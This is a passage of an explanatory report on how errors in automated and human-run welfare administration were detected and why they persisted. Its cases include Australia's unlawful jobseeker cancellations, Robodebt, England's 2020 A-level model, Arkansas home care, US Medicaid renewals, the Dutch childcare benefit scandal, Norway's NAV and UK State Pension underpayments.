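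Australian claimants had little chance of spotting the fault, because the system kept working as it had before the law was amended. A job seeker who lost her payment after a third failure got the penalty that the framework had always imposed, and only someone who had read the amended law would have known to object. Ines, by contrast, could see that something had changed when her childcare supplement fell from €130 to €30.

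Those affected were also less likely than most to have that knowledge. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with an average of 16% among users of the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. The unlawful cancellations were also rare, averaging about 36 a month in a system that manages more than 640,000 cases a month, and complaints are slow to reveal rare faults.

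### Why the quality checks missed it

Both agencies had quality checks, but they mostly tested whether the system and its staff were following the rules as the agencies understood them.

The department tested software before each release to check that the code matched its "business rules", the written instructions for programmers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone compared those rules with the legislation. Nobody had changed the rules after April 2022, so the software passed. Other checks covered whether providers had recorded demerits properly and whether decision-makers had suitable guidance and training.

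Services Australia's quality checks covered whether the legislation supported each decision, but the agency believed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so its checkers would probably have passed them. The agency also had a team that investigated serious harm to individual customers, but the team looked for signs of poor administration, and the file for each cancellation showed an official following the procedure correctly. Services Australia also had to send the department case studies of its penalties, but only when needed.

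All of these checks relied on the same mistaken understanding, so more of them would not have helped. A random audit would have worked only if the auditor had started from the current Act and asked what the official needed to decide before the payment stopped.

### Ten months from warning to pause

On 11 September 2023 the department met the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal service, about a related matter. The lawyers remarked that Services Australia's computer system might be imposing unlawful penalties. Detection therefore took about 17 months and was largely luck.

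The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a set of papers released under freedom of information, includes the department's dated record of what followed. The department first consulted Services Australia on how to word its request for legal advice. It sent the request on 20 October, almost six weeks after the warning, and asked for an answer by 3 November. The lawyers postponed several times, partly because they needed more information about how the system worked, and delivered a draft on 25 March 2024.

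After more questions and meetings, the lawyers' chief general counsel said in late May that new information made it necessary to reconsider the March draft. The lawyers gave the department's head, Secretary Natalie James, their likely conclusions at a meeting on 1 July. On 3 July they put these in writing and formally withdrew the draft, and James paused the cancellations the next day. The time to stop was 297 days. If the 985 unlawful cancellations were spread evenly, about 360 of them took place during that time.

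James told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that her department had treated the matter urgently, but that the system's "convoluted design" had made the legal question hard to answer. She said she did not have advice based on all the relevant facts until July. The withdrawal of the March draft partly supports her defence. The Ombudsman accepts that it is unclear whether James should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but says the department knew enough after receiving the March draft to act well before July.

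The Ombudsman has the better argument. A pause could have been lifted if the lawyers later found the cancellations lawful, and it would have affected only about 36 people a month. But a job seeker who lost four weeks' income might already be living below the poverty line. The law also no longer required anyone to cancel the payments, although refusing ever to use a power can raise legal questions.

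The department did not publicly announce the pause at the time. In November 2024, a note with its published data said that in July it appeared payments had been cancelled incorrectly, and that the department had "immediately stopped" the cancellations. If the discovery is dated to July, the department stopped almost at once. James first gave Parliament an official account in February 2025, after many details had emerged through the press and a welfare advocate's freedom-of-information request, according to Power to Persuade's *The TCF is a serious failure of public administration*. The department began contacting the affected job seekers in June 2025, more than three years after the first unlawful cancellations could have occurred.

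### The faults that staff found

The framework's software also had at least five faults of a more ordinary kind, and the department's own staff found them all.

| Fault | Known dates | How it came to light | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | July 2018 to April 2020 | IT staff | 1,165, including those affected by the next fault |
| Did the same after policy changes in December 2020 | Found in a later June | Department staff | Counted above |
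| Kept people in the zone after removal of a demerit | Found February 2024 | Regular assurance checks | 73 |
| Put people in the zone before their capability assessment was complete | July 2018 to May 2024 | Compliance and IT staff comparing the rules with the system | 88 |
| Cancelled payments two days early | Found late September 2024 | Department staff | Not yet known in November 2024 |
| Cancelled payments without considering whether to do so | April 2022 to September 2023 | Government lawyers | 964 |

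The first five faults made the software behave differently from how its designers intended, so staff could find them by comparing its behaviour with a written rule or a person's record. Staff could not find the unlawful cancellations this way because the software was working as its designers intended.

Staff weren't particularly quick, however. The first fault had existed for 21 months when they found it, and the one involving capability assessments had existed for nearly six years. They took more than another year to release a fix for the first. The fixes for the first two faults then caused the third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Any repair to a shared program, good or bad, affects every later case. Regular checks caught the new error.

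Finding the software faults did not lead staff to the legal fault either. They had already found the first software fault when the government was preparing the 2022 law, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman argues that this should have made the department more careful about the effects of the law's new wording.

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the computer system and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound or that its rules matched the law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) explains that the review covered only the department's own system, not Services Australia's systems or the decisions of its officials. The department nevertheless told its minister that there was no case for suspending the whole framework, given the "relatively low number of errors" among more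 than 640,000 cases a month. The low count is weak reassurance because it can include only errors that someone has found, and one known fault had gone unnoticed for nearly six years.

### Compensation and a possibly larger group

By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people and paid 604 of them about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,445 each. It offered compensation only to people whose payments it thought an official would have left in place after considering the question properly. Others could send in more information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair because it required people to reconstruct events from up to three years earlier, even though the agencies had made the error.

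The second investigation also found problems earlier in the process, with the private providers whose reports could put a job seeker in the Penalty Zone. Officials overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions, which was evidence of problems with those decisions, but the department did not appear to supervise the providers more strictly as a result. Services Australia's assessments often depended on how well job seekers could explain their circumstances to a stranger. Between July and September 2024, 61% of its findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements rested on newly disclosed information.

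The 964 may be a small part of the total. In September 2024 the department also paused cancellations under another provision, for people who did not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations above 300,000. In the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, James replied that most people who had failed to reconnect reported having a job three months later, so many of them may have lost nothing. This may be true, and it would also explain why few of them complained, but a person who had found work by the third month could still have needed the payment before then.

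In August 2026 her successor, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would remain paused until the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had safeguards, including human involvement in key decisions. Officials had been involved in all 985 of the unlawful cancellations, so human involvement will help only if it makes them consider whether to cancel. The department resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect on 26 October 2026 and expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027.

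### England's school grades: everyone looked on the same day

The fastest discovery came in England in 2020, after the government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the teachers to be generous, so it used a statistical model to adjust the grades. For most classes, the model set how many of each grade a school would get, largely from its past results, and assigned the grades in order of the teachers' ranking. An outstanding pupil could therefore miss a top grade if nobody at her school had recently earned one. In very small classes, the model relied on the teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

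Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades. The problem was noticed within hours, and protests began immediately. Four days later, on 17 August, the government and Ofqual announced that pupils would get their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

The University of Southampton's *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice* cites the A-level results as an example of people learning that a system has affected them only after it goes wrong. This is true of the individual results, but the use of a model was already public. Ofqual had consulted the public in April, and MPs on the Education Committee had warned in July that calculated grades might be unfair to some groups. Scotland had abandoned its adjusted results two days before England published.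 These warnings had much less effect than the results themselves, which hundreds of thousands of pupils could compare with the grades they and their teachers had expected.

The teachers' grades were an imperfect standard for judging the model. They would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so many of the model's reductions brought generous grades back to normal. But no one could tell a pupil whether her own reduction was one of these. The outcry showed that people found the method unacceptable, but it was weak evidence of how many individual grades were wrong.

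### Arkansas's home care: lawyers opened the program

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give elderly and disabled people on Medicaid. Nurses had previously set the hours using their judgement. They still visited each person and completed a long questionnaire, but the algorithm used the answers to put people into groups, and the group determined the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, had her weekly care cut from 56 hours to 32.

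Clients noticed at once that they had lost hours, but they could not tell whether the state had adopted a harsher policy or the computer had made a mistake. The nurses could not explain the results either. Many clients called Legal Aid of Arkansas, a charity that represents people who can't afford a lawyer. Its lawyers took the state to court, where they could examine how the algorithm worked and question those responsible for it. This revealed errors in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours.

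In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public before changing the rules, not because of the coding errors. By then the algorithm had been in use for about 28 months. A correctly programmed version would have been just as unlawful and would still have cut many people's care. The lawsuit revealed the coding errors because the lawyers had a reason to examine the program and the court gave them the means to do it.

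### Medicaid renewals: a regulator asked every state

American states must regularly check whether people on Medicaid still qualify. Federal rules require states to first check data they already hold, such as wage records, and to automatically renew anyone the data show is eligible. They may ask a person for a form only if this check doesn't confirm eligibility.

Some states' systems treated the household as a single unit. Suppose a mother's wages put her just above the limit for adults, while her two children are well below the higher limit for children. The state should renew the children automatically and send a form about the mother. These systems would instead send one form for the whole family, and if she did not return it, all three would lose their insurance.

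For three years the fault could do little of this harm, because states had agreed to keep almost everyone insured during the pandemic in return for extra federal money. States began removing people again in April 2023. On 30 August the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state telling it to check whether its system assessed people separately and, if it didn't, to stop removing affected people until the problem was fixed. By 21 September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the problem, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

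The regulator took up to five months from April to recognise the fault, though parts of it were probably much older. Once the regulator knew what to ask, it took three weeks to learn which states were affected. Families could hardly have found the pattern themselves, because a mother who had not returned a form would naturally blame herself, and a state official looking at her file would see that the form was missing.

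The case also weakens the hope that, when systems are run separately, a fault in one will stand out against the others. Thirty administrations had made the same mistake, so a state that compared itself with its neighbours might have found nothing unusual. The regulator had to compare their systems with the federal rule to find the mistake.

### What made the faults visible

| Case | Who first recognised or exposed the fault | Time to detection | Time to stop |
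|---|---|---|---|
| England's grades | Pupils, families and schools | Hours | 4 days |
| HMRC's Child Benefit checks | Callers, MPs and the press | About 10 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| Medicaid renewals | Federal regulator | Up to 5 months | Varied by state |
| Indiana's remote processing | State officials, after clients' complaints | Up to 15 months | At least 11 months |
| Australia's unlawful cancellations | Government lawyers | About 17 months | Almost 10 months |
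| Michigan's fraud findings | Claimants' lawyers | About 18 months | About 4 months |
| Arkansas's home care | Claimants' lawyers | Unclear | About 28 months from launch to court order |

Comparing these seven cases can help explain why some faults were easier to see than others. They can't show how long detection usually takes, because there are only seven and all of them became public.

The clearest advantage for detecting errors was having many people get their results at once. Pupils in England got theirs on the same morning, so families who suspected a mistake found thousands of others who did too within hours. Australia made its 985 unlawful cancellations at little more than one a day, spread across the country. If it had made them all on one morning, welfare advocates would probably have been questioning their legality by that afternoon. The disadvantage of simultaneous decisions is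 that everyone is harmed before anyone can object, and England reversed its results after some pupils had already lost university places.

People also need something to compare their result with. Pupils had their teachers' expectations, and Arkansas's clients, whose disabilities had not changed, had the hours they received the year before. Australia's job seekers had no such comparison, because the system cancelled payments in the same way before and after the law changed.

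People can notice a loss without suspecting a fault in the system that caused it. In Australia, people who lost four weeks' income could attribute it to a missed appointment, and in the Medicaid cases, people whose children lost health insurance could attribute it to a form they had not returned. Arkansas's clients had done nothing that could explain their losses. A fault can therefore be harder to detect when claimants are penalized for something they really did than when their benefits are cut for no apparent reason.

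Lawyers helped detect the fault in three of the seven cases because they compared decisions with the law, while staff compared them with the agency's procedures. In Michigan and Arkansas, the lawyers worked for the people affected and saw many similar files. In Australia, they worked for the government and came across the fault while discussing something else. A job seeker with a lawyer could have raised the same question in 2022 by asking what the official had considered before cancelling her payment. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the letters did not sufficiently explain the penalties and that the agencies gave unclear information on how to seek a review.

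## Why do some errors continue after officials know of them?

After government lawyers questioned Australia's jobseeker cancellations, the department took almost ten months to pause them. Two larger failures continued for years after officials knew of the problem. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare debts that often did not exist, and the Dutch tax authority took back whole years of childcare benefit over small mistakes. Inquiries into both obtained internal papers and questioned senior officials, so it is possible to trace how far the warnings went.

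### How income averaging creates a debt

Australians on income support report what they earn each fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office's figures come from employers and often cover a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, since renamed Services Australia, compared these figures with people's reported earnings by income averaging, which means dividing the pay in the tax records evenly among the fortnights.

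Suppose a shop worker earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and is on benefit from January to June. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 evenly over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, or A$500 each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the computer will calculate that the department overpaid her by A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total, even though she owes nothing.

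Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it can misstate the earnings of the many people on benefits who work casual shifts or only part of the year. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake when it averaged claimants' wages over a quarter.

Robodebt also made recipients prove that they had not been overpaid. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that compliance officers used to review the most suspicious mismatches by hand, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference. If she did not reply, or the department rejected her explanation, it assumed an overpayment, raised a debt and added a 10% fee. The shop worker could disprove the debt with payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11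 tax year, and few people keep payslips that long.

The government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*. In June 2021 a court approved a settlement worth at least A$1.8 billion, mostly money that the government returned or stopped demanding. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle an appeal that drew on evidence from a later public inquiry.

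### The advice before launch

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), traced the objections back to 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that year that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, according to a later summary of the findings by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The broadcaster SBS reports that a former director at Social Services told the hearings the advice was "black and white". Human Services also had evidence that averaging was inaccurate. When it compared averaged debts with ones its staff had worked out by hand, just over 95% were different.

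The officials who devised the scheme were not lawyers, and they had misread a provision that allows averaging in a few situations. In January 2015 Social Services sent Human Services its objections. A general manager at Human Services then removed words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief for the minister, along with any mention of a need to change the law. In March a Cabinet committee approved the proposal, which contained an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

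A trial with 2,600 recipients soon showed that the department would have to rely on averaging often, because about 60% did not respond when it tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but did not send it. The first version of the scheme, which staff operated by hand, began on 1 July 2015, and the online version followed a year later.

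The fault had therefore been recognised before the scheme produced any debts. A remedy then depended on getting someone with authority to accept the problem, rather than on a long search for the fault like those that delayed remedies in Michigan and Arkansas.

### Four years of warnings

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a staff help desk and her director that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to the secretary in January 2017, and the Royal Commission found that the secretary failed to engage with her concerns.

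By then the press had reported many similar complaints. Human Services had disclosed that about 80% of its first letters between July and December 2016 led to a debt. Critics took this to mean that the other 20% were wrong, which the department denied. The 80% figure did not measure accuracy either, because recipients who ignored the letter or had lost their payslips could end up with a debt even if they owed nothing. The minister, Alan Tudge, also used information about individual recipients in the media. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power, partly because it discouraged other people from speaking out.

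Tudge made some improvements, including a manual step before the department used averaging to calculate a debt. This put a person back into the process but did not remove the fault, and the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017 and asked whether it was lawful. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice. It obtained new advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, then gave the Ombudsman both documents and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme after the first. The head of Social Services also signed a letter saying that the scheme was lawful, without checking. The Ombudsman relied heavily on this assurance, so an investigation that could have ended the scheme instead produced a report, in April 2017, that ministers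 and officials cited in its defence for two years.

Human Services had meanwhile hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's practical problems. PwC had almost finished a critical report when, according to the Royal Commission, the secretary decided that the department should not receive it.

Recipients who contested a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decides cases afresh. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Kyrou counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level. An appeal would usually have led to a public ruling, but Human Services never appealed. In May 2018 one of its staff advised against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into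 the public arena". The department kept using averaging for everyone else, arguing that tribunal members disagreed, although about four in five of these decisions questioned averaging. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of appeals admitted never reading Carney's decision.

A Social Services official who was worried about the scheme did get outside legal advice in August 2018. The law firm delivered a draft that did not support averaging, and the department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. (The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments should finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.)

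Court cases finally ended the practice. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in February 2019, and Human Services recalculated it five days later. In March government lawyers advised that she had a good chance of winning and suggested asking a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. Human Services took five months to send the Solicitor-General the papers. He advised on 24 September that this use of averaging was unlawful. The responsible minister learned of the advice five weeks later, and on 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. The scheme closed in June 2020.

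The time to stop depends on whose recognition of the fault counts:

| Starting point | Time until the announcement |
|---|---|
| First debts under the scheme, despite the 2014 advice | 4 years 4 months |
| Carney's tribunal ruling | 2 years 8 months |
| Outside lawyers' draft advice | 15 months |
| Solicitor-General's opinion | 8 weeks |

The first row is the fairest, since Social Services had recognised the problem before the debts began.

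Corruption alone does not explain why Robodebt continued. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Human Services general manager had intentionally misled Social Services staff during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including the former secretary of Human Services and the department's chief lawyer.

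### The Dutch affair: one mistake, a whole year's benefit

Dutch parents can claim an allowance that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. For years the tax authority took an "all or nothing" approach to errors. A parent who had paid too little of her share of the cost, or whose paperwork was incomplete, could lose the entire allowance.

For example, a father might have a childcare bill of €10,000 and receive €9,000 towards it. He should pay the remaining €1,000 but pays only €800. Because 98% of the bill has been paid, a proportionate rule would make him repay 2% of his allowance, or €180. Under "all or nothing" he owes the full €9,000, fifty times as much. If officials also decided that he had acted with malice or gross negligence, he could not repay in instalments. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that many accusations rested on minor omissions such as a missing signature.

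The tax authority used a statistical model to choose some of the families it checked. The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. A model of this kind can end up learning from the applications it flagged. Amnesty International, which studied the tax authority's model in 2021, reported that the system did not show officials why it had selected an application. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority had found that the model used applicants' nationality as an indicator, which it judged discriminatory.

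An official who opens a flagged file without knowing why it was flagged has nothing specific to check. She may search until she finds something wrong, and many honest families' files contain some mistake. The flag would then seem correct, even if the mistake had nothing to do with the model's score.

The tax authority also pursued whole groups of parents at once when it suspected fraud at a childcare provider. Officials called this the 80/20 approach because they assumed that about 80% of such a group were at fault. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, found that officials had knowingly risked pursuing law-abiding parents. In a case known as CAF 11, the authority stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency.

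### Was it the model, the law or the officials?

The model helped decide who came under suspicion, and because it used nationality, that burden fell unevenly. But no one lost money just by being flagged. Under a proportionate rule, the father in the example would have lost €180 whether officials had found his file through a model, a tip-off or a random audit. CAF 11 also shows that families could suffer without a high risk score, because that investigation began with suspicions about the agency.

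The size of the repayments came from the law and how officials and judges applied it. Parliament had passed rigid legislation without a hardship clause, so officials had little scope to excuse an honest mistake. But according to the Dutch House of Representatives, officials and the administrative courts were also harsher than the legislation required. The strongest evidence is that the Council of State, acting as the highest administrative court, changed its position on "all or nothing" in October 2019 without waiting for a new law. Officials could presumably have adopted a milder reading years earlier, although this would have meant departing from a practice that the court then upheld.

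Tax authority officials made other choices themselves. They chose to treat parents as a group and decided which parents had been grossly negligent, and removing the model would not have changed either decision.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the legislation was sound, but Human Services programmed the computer to do something the legislation did not allow. Replacing income averages with fortnightly pay records would have removed most of the false debts. In the Netherlands, even a perfectly accurate model would have sent officials to more files with real errors, and they would then have demanded €9,000 from parents who should have repaid €180.

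### Dutch warnings from 2011 to 2019

Dutch members of parliament had raised the plight of parents at another childminding agency by 2011, but the tax authority did not change its approach. In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not understood the rules. The minister received letters about it that winter.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, wrote a memo about CAF 11. She called the decision to stop the allowances unlawful and advised the authority to compensate the families, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021). Officials discussed the memo but did not follow the advice.

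That August the National Ombudsman criticised the authority, in a report on the same case, for putting parents in an impossible position. Officials treated CAF 11 as an isolated problem that they had already solved. They did not offer the parents full compensation. It took until March 2020 for two further reviews to establish that the problem was much wider.

People outside the administration kept pressing the case. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the CAF 11 families, fought the decisions for years. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned the government but often received poor answers. Journalists at the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw obtained confidential documents. According to NL Times' *Finance State Sec. withheld info on childcare allowance debacle*, RTL and Trouw reported that the junior finance minister, Menno Snel,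 had known of many more victims than he had told parliament about. In November 2019 a government-appointed committee found institutional bias at the tax authority, and the government agreed to compensate the CAF 11 parents.

Parliament waited even longer for Palmen's memo, which the government sent to the Tweede Kamer in November 2020, three years and eight months after she wrote it. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), a PwC study that the prime minister had promised after MPs asked who had seen the memo, traces its path. RTL and Trouw later reported that the memo had come up at crisis talks in 2019 in front of two top officials who told the inquiry under oath that they had not known of it. The finance ministry also confirmed that it had received a "signal" that someone might have deliberately misplaced the memo, though this does not prove that anyone did (NL Times,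 *Finance Ministry had "signal" that critical memo in allowance scandal was made to disappear*).

Repair was even slower. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024. Palmen became junior finance minister in December 2024.

### When a false debt looks like a saving

Officials may keep a faulty system running because it appears to work. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt before anyone had tested the system, and each debt it raised seemed to bring those savings closer. The shop worker's A$2,275 would have counted towards the savings until she proved that she did not owe it. A more accurate calculation would have found less debt, so a manager with a savings target had little reason to ask for one.

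The desire to save money explains the Dutch case less well. The tax authority drew up a business case for closer checks on benefits, but the Dutch House of Representatives puts more emphasis on politicians' eagerness to tackle fraud and their wish for efficient administration. Pressure to save money and pressure to tackle fraud can both leave errors hidden in the figures, because money recovered from an honest parent looks the same as money recovered from a fraudster unless someone counts wrongful recoveries separately.

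### Winning a case without changing the rule

Australian recipients could win at the tribunal without changing the scheme. The department cancelled or recalculated the individual's debt, kept the ruling out of public view by not appealing, and kept using averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* cites the Royal Commission's finding that this protected Social Services from bad publicity. It also left the next recipient to make the same argument without knowing that it had already succeeded hundreds of times.

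In the Netherlands, by contrast, the courts had created a precedent, but it favoured the tax authority. Parents who went to court before October 2019 could expect to lose, and each loss gave officials another reason to think the practice was lawful. Publishing judgments would have helped a great deal in Australia, but it would not have helped these parents, who needed the judges to reconsider.

Dutch and Australian officials both interpreted complaints narrowly. Dutch officials treated the Ombudsman's criticism as applying only to CAF 11, and Australian officials treated a tribunal ruling as applying only to the person who had won it.

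### The cost of admitting it

Fear of exposure is a good explanation in both cases. The Dutch House of Representatives lists fear of financial and legal consequences and bad publicity among the explanations it heard for the delay. In Australia, accepting that averaging was unlawful meant giving up future savings and refunding past debts.

The longer an error continues, the more harm it does and the less incentive officials have to report it. If a scheme wrongly collects A$10 million a month, an official who speaks up after one month has to explain why A$10 million was wrongly collected. After three years the total is A$360 million, and she may also have to explain why she kept quiet.

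The Royal Commission thought something like this had happened to the chief lawyer of Human Services. In early 2018 a new secretary, Renée Leon, asked the lawyer whether the department had made an error. If the lawyer had answered frankly, she would have faced the question of why she had not given the same advice in 2017. She assured Leon that the legal position was strong. Leon had not helped create the scheme, but a new head could not judge its legality without honest advice from people who had been there longer.

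### Two departments, and managers in between

Both governments had also made different departments responsible for writing the policy and carrying it out. In Australia, Social Services was responsible for welfare law and Human Services ran the payments. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for childcare policy, and the tax authority, part of the Ministry of Finance, paid the allowance. The department that understood the law could object but had no power to stop the payments, while the agency with that power could say that the policy was another department's responsibility.

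Divided responsibility can also help expose a fault. Social Services' separate lawyers spotted the legal problem in 2014, and officials outside the Dutch tax authority warned about repayments in 2013. Merging the departments might have removed these second opinions. Neither country had a rule about what had to happen after one department told another that its programme was unlawful or unfair.

Errors may continue partly because middle managers do not pass on bad news. There is some evidence for this in Australia, where the brief on the trial and the outside lawyers' draft were not passed on, and the secretary did not hear about the adverse tribunal rulings. In the Netherlands, benefits officials did not take Palmen's memo to the head of the tax authority in March 2017.

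But ministers and top officials received other warnings directly. Taylor wrote to the secretary, who in July 2017 also received a summary of a speech in which a leading barrister had criticised Robodebt's legal basis. The Dutch minister had the letters from parents. A better system for passing on warnings would have given them more evidence, but they already had enough to start asking questions.

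### What officials said in their defence

Officials in both countries said they were following established practice. This is a reasonable defence for Dutch officials, at least before October 2019, because the courts kept agreeing with them. It is much weaker for the Australians, because Human Services had used averaging before Robodebt only rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement, and alongside other evidence that their income was steady.

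Others said they had relied on someone else. The Royal Commission accepted that it was reasonable for Leon to trust her chief lawyer at first. It was more critical of her conduct in March 2019, when she told the Ombudsman that the scheme's legality was "not uncertain" and persuaded him to drop a section on it from a follow-up report. The former head of Social Services could likewise rely on his staff to draft a letter, but he had publicly vouched for the legality of the whole scheme without asking what advice his department held.

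Australian ministers cited their duty to support Cabinet decisions. Tudge believed this duty bound him to carry out the scheme. Stuart Robert, the minister when it ended, gave the same reason for defending its accuracy in interviews. The Royal Commission said that Tudge could have taken his concerns to a senior colleague, and that Cabinet solidarity did not require Robert to quote statistics he knew could not be right.

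Dutch officials also said they had been waiting for other people to finish their work. They did not take Palmen's memo further in 2017 because the Ombudsman was already investigating and a working group was considering compensation. Later, compensation had to wait for the government's advisory committee. Waiting for advice can be a sensible reason to delay compensation, since a hasty scheme may pay the wrong people, but it is a poor reason to keep taking money from people under a rule that may be unlawful. Human Services had shown that it could stop while it looked for an answer. From February to August 2017, it suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but not completed a review, and then resumed it.

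## Do administrations run by people notice their mistakes sooner?

Officials who decide each case themselves may often spot a fault sooner than Robodebt's was spotted, but officials in Norway, Britain and Australia misapplied benefit rules for years, and in one case for decades, before anyone recognised the pattern. Inquiries have since reconstructed what happened. Because governments order inquiries into scandals, these cases show that human administration can be very slow to find its mistakes, but not how long it takes on average.

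### Norway: sick pay in another country

Norway is outside the European Union but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), whose members apply many EU rules. People on Norwegian sick pay may therefore travel to another EEA country and keep their benefit. The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) instead enforced a requirement in Norway's National Insurance Act to stay in the country. According to *Blindsonen* (2020), the report of the Norwegian government's official inquiry, NAV made the same mistake with two other benefits, one for people whose health limits their ability to work and one for people caring for someone who is ill.

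NAV accused people of fraud for trips they had a right to take. Prosecutors charged some of them, courts convicted them, and some went to prison. Courts have since fully or partly acquitted some of those convicted.

The mistake became public in the autumn of 2019. Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years* reports that 2,400 people were branded as benefit cheats. The University of Oslo refers to at least 80 people falsely accused of fraud, probably because it counts only criminal cases. That article's title gives the duration as seven years, but NewsInEnglish.no reports that the official inquiry blamed failures over 26 years in the ministry, the judicial system and NAV. The longer period appears to start in 1994, when the EEA agreement took effect, and the shorter one in 2012, when revised EU social security rules began to apply in Norway. The mistake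 therefore took about seven years or about 25 to detect, depending on the start date.

Defendants in the Norwegian cases had more human review than almost any benefit claimant gets. An official from the welfare agency NAV, a prosecutor and a judge all considered each case. The judge was independent of NAV, but that did not help defendants when the judge interpreted the law as NAV did. The labour minister later wrote that "no one asked the necessary questions".

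Accounts differ on whether this was only ignorance. An internal report by Terje Klepp, a former auditing director at NAV, listed a lack of competence among the main causes. Øyvind Stiansen, a researcher at the University of Oslo, considers that explanation seriously flawed, because the National Insurance Court, which hears benefit appeals, had already ruled on the issue several times. Both may be right about different years. NAV's staff may well have misunderstood EEA law at first, but they had less excuse once a court had explained it. The delay after the first of those rulings therefore counts as time to stop.

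Some NAV officials had been applying EEA law correctly all along, while others broke it. In *A Social Security Scandal with Deep Roots*, Talleraas (2019) describes studying how individual officials handled sickness benefits abroad in 2015 and 2016, and hearing that they applied the rules inconsistently. But when an official correctly let a patient travel, nothing in the file alerted colleagues who would have refused.

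### Britain: reminders that nobody set

Before 2016, a British pensioner without a full record of National Insurance contributions could get a top-up based on her husband's record. She might also qualify for more money when he died, or when she turned 80. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relied on its caseworkers to make these increases.

Suppose a woman retires in 2008 on a small pension, and her husband will reach pension age in 2012. The caseworker who handles her claim should set a reminder on the computer for 2012. If he forgets, her pension stays the same that year instead of increasing. She gets no letter refusing the increase, and unless she knows the rules, she has no reason to think anything is wrong.

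The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) found that caseworkers sometimes failed to set the reminders. DWP had also prioritised new claims over the reminders that did come up, and caseworkers who acted on them made further mistakes. They had to consult at least three computer systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood. After DWP moved the work to a few national centres, different teams dealt with different parts of a claim and no one was responsible for the whole award, much as in Indiana's call centres.

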